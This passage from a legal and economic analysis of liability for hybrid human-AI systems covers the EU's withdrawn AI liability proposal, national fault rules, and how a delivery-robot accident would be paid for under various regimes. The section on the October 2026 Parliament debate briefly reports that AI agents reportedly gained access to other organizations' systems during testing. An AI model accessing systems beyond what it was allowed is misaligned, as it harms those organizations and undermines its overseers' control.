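| The software proposed a path, the operator approved it, and the software drove it | Probably |
| The software suggested a path, and the operator steered the car along it | Probably not |
| The software should have asked for help and did not | Yes, if somebody's fault lay behind the failure |

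This distinction makes sense for causation. If an operator steers a car into a fence, the claimant does not need a presumption to connect the steering with the damage. But the claimant may not know at first who was steering. A claimant who suspected the software could still have asked for disclosure, and might have learned from the records that a person had been driving.

### How the directive failed

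Parliament and the national governments did little with the proposal until they had finished the AI Act. In 2024 the Commission's staff circulated a version updated to match the Act (Council of the EU, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). That September, a study by Parliament's researchers recommended turning the proposal into a regulation on liability for software in general. By May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive "premature and unnecessary", according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

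The Commission announced in its work program of February 11, 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American pressure may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit. The Commission approved the withdrawal on July 16 and published the notice on October 6, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

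Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had argued that companies would face 27 different liability regimes without it. Both arguments are partly right. The directive would have given claimants in every country a minimum of help, but each country could have offered more, and the help would have depended on 27 national concepts of fault.

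Andrea Bertolini (2025), a private law professor, made a stronger case against the directive in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee that came out eight days after the Commission had approved the withdrawal. Bertolini argued that claimants would have had to prove so much before the presumption applied that it would have been of little use, and that courts would soon have gone back to familiar national rules, especially strict liability. Bertolini thought adopting the directive unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, since a weak directive could block a better one later. But Bertolini also rejected plain withdrawal, because countries would then write their own rules. Germany had already legislated on automated driving, and Italy was considering an AI bill.

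Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator for the victim to sue. That operator could insure itself, include the cost in its prices and recover money from other businesses in the chain. Bertolini's second choice was a fault-based rule written specifically for high-risk systems. Part of Bertolini's reasoning applies directly to hybrid systems. When people and machines perform a task together, it is difficult and expensive to work out which of them caused the harm, and several liability rules may apply at once.

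A single defendant would spare the victim that work. But Bertolini defined the operator as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, which could describe both S and R in the delivery robot example. Legislators would still have to choose one of them, as German law does by making the vehicle's keeper liable. Bertolini also suggested using the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer, roughly the business that develops a system and the one that uses it. Those categories would fit these two companies better.

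On December 3, 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal of the AI liability proposal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reported that center-right opposition was decisive and that progressive members gave up the idea to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

### The argument in 2026

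Parliament debated AI liability again on October 22, 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly gained access to other organizations' systems during testing. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, the manufacturer pays. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

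The charger example supports the Product Liability Directive, which now covers software, more than the withdrawn proposal, under which victims would still have had to prove fault. But a business whose computers an AI agent has broken into can't claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. The AI Act doesn't compensate victims either. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes an interview in which Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, made this point. The Commission had said much the same in its 2022 proposal.

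Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant. He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules covered some of the same issues. Calls for a new directive had not led to a proposal by late October.

### What national law now covers

Without a directive, national law governs most claims that don't involve a defective product, including those against a careless remote operator or the operator's employer. The law of the country where the damage occurs applies by default. The EU's new right to disclosure covers only product liability claims, so someone who sues a fleet company for negligence has to rely on whatever access to documents national courts allow.

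Road accidents are the easiest cases, because many countries don't require a pedestrian to prove fault. Germany holds the vehicle's keeper liable. In France, a 1985 law lets pedestrians and cyclists injured in an accident involving a motor vehicle recover compensation for their injuries almost regardless of who was at fault. They normally don't have to prove whether a person or a program was driving.

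Liability for harm done by machines other than road vehicles differs greatly between countries. French law has a general rule that the keeper of a thing is liable without fault for the harm it does. Since 1941 the courts have defined the keeper as whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, and they presume that the owner is the keeper. They have sometimes treated the maker as keeper of a thing's structure and the user as keeper of its behavior, which resembles the split between backend and frontend operators. A guest burned by a household robot in Lyon can sue its keeper without proving fault, though the owner may argue that control had passed to the company's remote employee. German law has no such general rule, so a guest burned in Munich would normally have to prove that somebody was careless or that the robot was defective.

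## How would each approach decide the same accident?

In this invented accident, a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian on a sidewalk and breaks the pedestrian's hip. The loss is $300,000 if this happens in the United States and €300,000 if it happens in the EU. Company D built the robot and writes all its software, including the screens that remote operators use. Company F bought the robot and runs it as part of a fleet. F hired vendor V to supply the remote operators, who answer the robot's questions but never steer it. V employs and supervises the operators, while F writes the rules for answering and can take any operator off F's work. The pedestrian did nothing careless.

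The accident could happen in four ways:

- Software error: the robot misjudges the space beside the pedestrian and drives on when a careful person would have waited. No operator is connected.
- No request: pallets block half the sidewalk. The software can't tell what is behind them and should stop and ask, but it keeps going.
- Careless answer: the robot stops and asks whether the shape ahead is an empty bag. The picture clearly shows a person crouching to tie a shoe, but the operator is reading a message and answers "yes".
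- Misleading screen: the prompt reads "Pallets gone?" and the operator, who can see that they are, answers "yes". The software treats this as permission to drive on. The video is two seconds old, and the pedestrian has since stepped into the gap.

The table shows who pays, leaving aside claims that a company was itself careless, for instance by putting too few operators on shift. It assumes that D sold the robot after the new EU rules began to apply. Strict operator liability is based on the European Parliament's 2020 draft, assuming that delivery robots are on the high-risk list.

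| Approach | Software error | No request | Careless answer | Misleading screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed servant, one employer | Nobody | Nobody | V | Nobody |
| Dual vicarious liability | Nobody | Nobody | V and F | Nobody |
| American product liability | D | D | Probably nobody | D |
| EU Product Liability Directive | D | D | Probably nobody | D |
| Strict operator liability | F, D and probably V | F, D and probably V | F, D and probably V | F, D and probably V |

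Under vicarious liability, the employer is liable only if the operator answered carelessly, because the doctrine requires a worker who did something wrong. A careful operator misled by the screen did nothing wrong, since most people would have given the same answer.

Under the one-employer rule, V is liable for the careless answer because it shared command of its operators with F but never gave it up. If F's rules had governed nearly everything the operators did, as the nightclub's rules did for its doorman, F would probably be liable instead. Under dual liability, the pedestrian can collect from either company. If V has no money or insurance, the pedestrian collects 300,000 more under dual liability than under the one-employer rule.

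If the operator answered carelessly, the product claims mostly fail because the robot and the screen worked as D intended. An American claimant could still argue that D should have required a second opinion before the robot drove over anything. In the EU, the pedestrian could argue that the operators' answers are a related service and therefore part of the robot. D would reply that it never authorized the service's connection to the robot, since F hired V.

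D's position is much worse with the misleading screen, because D wrote a prompt that asked about pallets and used the answer to decide about people. Although both cells are marked "D", the pedestrian's claim is easier to prove in the EU, where a court can order D to disclose its records and may presume the defect. In the United States, the pedestrian will probably need an expert to propose a better screen.

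Under strict operator liability, the pedestrian does not have to find out which version of events happened. Under the Expert Group's earlier plan, only the operator with more control over the risk, who could be D or F, would have been strictly liable.

### When the vendor cannot pay

Real accidents often have several causes. Suppose the screen was misleading, but the operator also ignored a warning that the video was delayed, and F had sent the robot into a street where it knew the signal was poor. An American jury puts 50% of the fault on D, 20% on F and 30% on V, which is insolvent and uninsured.

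V's 30% might be too high. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that a person's share of fault should depend on whether the conditions allowed meaningful judgment, and two-second-old video allows little. If the jury still settles on those numbers, what the pedestrian collects depends on the state's rule on sharing liability.

| Rule | D pays | F pays | V pays | Pedestrian receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
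| Several liability: each owes only its own share | 150,000 | 60,000 | 0 of 90,000 | 210,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 214,286 | 85,714 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Several liability, with F also the operator's employer | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

For joint and several liability, the table shows what D and F bear after settling up between themselves. They divide V's unpaid 90,000 in the ratio of their fault, five to two. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that American courts and statutes commonly divide unpaid shares this way, and they cite a California decision that rejected an equal split.

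In the last row, F owes the operator's 30% as well as its own 20%, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a Restatement rule to that effect. For the pedestrian, dual vicarious liability can therefore replace joint and several liability when the vendor is insolvent, but it would not help if D were insolvent.

Many states compromise by making a defendant owe the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 51%. At 50%, D would pay 150,000. If the jury shifted one percentage point of fault from F to D, D would owe the full 300,000 and the pedestrian would receive 90,000 more. In Pennsylvania, where the threshold is 60%, a court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45% and held the employer liable for the whole loss.

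In the EU, D would owe the pedestrian all 300,000 if the defective screen contributed to the accident.

Juries might not divide the fault so neatly. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants short descriptions of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call and a leaked manuscript. About a third of those who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI itself. After learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they had to reassign that share. In 71 of the 97 affected judgments, they gave part of it to the victim or the AI's user. In 26 of them, the shift was larger than it would have been if they had divided the AI's share in proportion to the fault they had already assigned to the other parties.

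Three participants had started with the same division of responsibility: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. One later gave the AI's whole share to the company, so the victim still bore 10% and would receive 270,000 on a loss of 300,000. Another spread the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their shares, so the victim bore 12% and would receive 264,000. The third did not reassign it, so the victim bore 25% and would receive 225,000.

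The participants were online volunteers who judged alone, and none of the stories involved a robot. Still, F resembles the user in these stories, so jurors angry at a robot may blame F more than its conduct deserves. Nguyen and colleagues suggest keeping joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. That would protect a victim when a user can't pay, but not when a jury shifts the robot's share of the blame onto the victim.

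### What the contracts do afterwards

D, F and V will have signed contracts before the accident, probably with indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. Suppose that V is solvent and the companies settle up after the pedestrian has received 300,000. The fault is still 50% D's, 20% F's and 30% V's.

| Promise | D bears | F bears | V bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
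| V covers F for claims about remote operation | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| F covers D for claims about the robot's use | 0 | 210,000 | 90,000 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |

The last row assumes that V's promise covers what F has to pay D. V, which probably has the least money of the companies, then bears the whole loss, although the jury put 70% of the fault on the others. If V goes bankrupt, F can collect only what V's insurance will pay, and F could have to pay all 300,000 itself because it still has to cover D.

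These contract terms do not bind the pedestrian, as the crane case showed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about contracts between AI providers and deployers. The EU Directive also prevents D from using a contract to limit its liability to the pedestrian. Between the companies, many American courts will enforce a promise to cover another company's own carelessness only if the contract says so clearly.

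Indemnities can undo a liability rule's intended effect on behavior. If F covers D for every claim, D saves nothing directly by fixing the prompt. F could offer a lower price for robots that cause more claims, but only if it can identify them before buying.

### A price for accidents that nobody could have avoided

Li, Faure and Havu's *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022) points out that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so liability rules must still give the people involved reasons to be careful. This is difficult in a hybrid system because several parties can prevent accidents in different ways.

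*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. A careless user pays for the accidents that carelessness causes, and a careless victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. D would therefore pay for the software error, the missing request and the misleading screen, and the pedestrian would not need an expert to find a defect. F or V would pay for the careless answer. The model treats the robot's user as one party, so a court would still need the lent-worker cases to choose between F and V.

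In the model, the expected cost of accidents is

w × z × p × L ÷ r

where w is how much the robots run, z is how much time potential victims spend around them, p is the probability of an accident given how careful everyone is, L is the loss, and r is what the manufacturer spends on safety research. Suppose that w × z × p × L comes to 16, with money in millions.

| Spent on research (r) | Accident costs (16 ÷ r) | Total |
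|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |

Society does best when the manufacturer spends 4 million on research. A manufacturer that pays for the accidents bears the full cost, so it also does best at 4 million. If it never pays for them, liability gives it no reason to spend anything. Ordinary product liability lies in between, because the manufacturer has to spend enough to avoid a defect but gains nothing in court from spending more. Guerra and colleagues doubt that judges could work out the right amount of research, so they prefer to make the manufacturer pay for the accidents and let it decide how much to spend.

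The disadvantage is that if F's operators are careful, F pays for no accidents and may run its robots too much. D can correct this by charging for use. If accidents cost 4 million over 2 million hours of operation, a fee of 2 per hour would pass the cost on to F, which would then send out a robot only when the delivery was worth the fee. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also predicts that model providers will pass liability downstream through higher fees. It adds that more liability can raise safety spending but can also reduce it, by leaving every company in the chain with less profit to spend.

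In this model D pays nothing when an operator's carelessness is the main cause. That is a weakness for hybrid systems, because a manufacturer could send doubtful cases to tired operators and avoid paying for some of the resulting accidents. American product liability law handles this better, since a jury can hold D responsible for failing to design for a predictable mistake. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no country has tried their rule and that their predictions about it are theoretical.

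*Liability or No Liability* (Parisi, 2023) extends the rule to anyone who controls an outside risk, such as the company that maintains a toll road. In the case of the late video, that could include the mobile network. But Parisi accepts that only one party can bear the residual loss. In the case of the misleading screen, D's prompt and the slow connection both contributed, so someone would have to decide beforehand which matters more.

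### Fewer questions, less attention

Making the manufacturer pay for harm can also reduce the number of handovers. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that costs its maker 25 to develop with high autonomy and 5 with low autonomy. People are less attentive when the machine seldom needs them, so each intervention does more harm on average.

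| Autonomy | How often a person must step in | Average harm when they do | Maker's profit if the user pays for harm | Maker's profit if the maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 7 | 1 |

If users pay for the harm, the maker earns more from the low-autonomy machine, which needs more human help, but if the maker pays, only the high-autonomy machine is profitable. With no machine, a person does the job every time and the average harm is 10. The low-autonomy machine raises this to 12 (60% of 20), while the high-autonomy machine lowers it to 6. A partly autonomous machine can therefore cause more harm than having no machine, although in this example it still saves its users enough work to be worth having.

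Making the maker pay for harm slows adoption, because the maker earns slightly more by raising its price and selling only to the 75% of buyers who know how inattentive they will be. The assumption that some buyers don't know this fits a household robot better than a fleet, since F can measure how its operators behave. Remote operators who handle requests from many robots all day may also stay more alert than a driver whose car needs help once a month.

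A robot can also send fewer requests because its maker has set it to ask less often, as in the "no request" version of the accident. Vicarious liability gives D and F no reason to avoid this, because an operator can't carelessly answer a request that was never sent. If D must pay for harm the software causes on its own, D gains from fewer requests only when the robot can manage without them.

### Paying for careful operators

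Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models an online clinic that resembles a remote center. Doctors can confirm an AI diagnosis in five minutes and be wrong 10% of the time, or make their own in ten minutes and be wrong 5% of the time. Each error costs 2,000, so the slower method reduces expected error losses by 100 per patient, but it requires extra effort from the doctor, valued at 60. A doctor who bears less than 60% of the cost of errors therefore confirms the AI's answer. In the main example, the clinic leaves its doctors with 40% and accepts the quick method, because shifting more of the loss onto them would cost too much in legal expenses and resignations.

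V's operators could not pay 60% of the cost of a broken hip, so threatening them with liability would achieve little. Their employer can instead require careful checking and give them time for it. At Xiao's rate of 50 patients an hour, the slower method prevents 2.5 errors an hour, worth 5,000, and requires at least four more doctors at 200 an hour each. Xiao chose the numbers to illustrate the model, but they show why a company that pays for its operators' mistakes might hire more of them. An insolvent V would have no such reason, but F would under dual liability.

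Whether the human or the software maker should pay may change as the software improves. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study professionals who rely on generative AI and can check its answers with some effort. Making the professional liable is better only if it leads to checking that matters. Once the software is accurate enough, the developer should pay. At intermediate accuracy, better software can do harm, because people stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. In the careless-answer version of the accident, the robot asked the operator because its software could not decide, so a rule that freed the operator's employer from paying would weaken the only check.

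People may also trust the software too much. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that full liability for the user works best when users judge the software's accuracy correctly. When users overestimate it, giving the manufacturer a share of the liability can improve the software and sometimes make users more careful. Sharing liability suits systems in which the robot proposes a path and an operator approves it, because the manufacturer decides how confident the proposal looks on the screen.

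### Who gains from good records?

Under several liability, every company wants records that show the others were at fault. Guerra and colleagues expect their rule to encourage recording, since a manufacturer can avoid paying by proving that somebody else was careless. But D would have more reason to record what the operator did than what its own software missed. The EU partly corrects this by presuming a defect when a company withholds evidence, and the Expert Group's proposed presumption for missing logs would have gone further.

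Under strict operator liability, the companies would need the logs only to divide the loss among themselves. D would want the recordings of V's screens, and V would want the robot's sensor data. They could require each other to keep both by contract, which a pedestrian can't do.

### Keeping control off the books

F can also respond to liability by changing how its arrangements look. Arlen and MacLeod (*Beyond Master-Servant*, 2005) argue that vicarious liability discourages companies from supervising workers directly, because they are liable for employees but usually not for independent contractors. They argue that it also encourages companies to hire contractors who cannot pay damages. F's lawyers might therefore advise it to stop writing rules for V's operators, even if the rules prevent accidents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies could similarly avoid liability by failing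 to control the AI programs they run.

Outsourcing does not always shield a company from liability, however. According to Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, the common belief that it does is incomplete. The paper's examples include banks that use independent call centers. Strict operator liability would remove most of F's reason to keep its distance from V, since F would pay for V's mistakes whether or not it supervised V, and supervision would prevent some of them.

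If F and V called the operators "advisers" and a court accepted that advisers owe pedestrians no duty of care, the pedestrian would have only a weak product claim over the careless answer. Under manufacturer residual liability, the same ruling would make D pay, because nobody would legally count as careless. D would then have a reason to argue that the operator was more than an adviser, and the records to support that argument. If one company were D, F and V, nobody on its side would have a reason to argue this, but under manufacturer residual liability the company would pay whichever label the court accepted.
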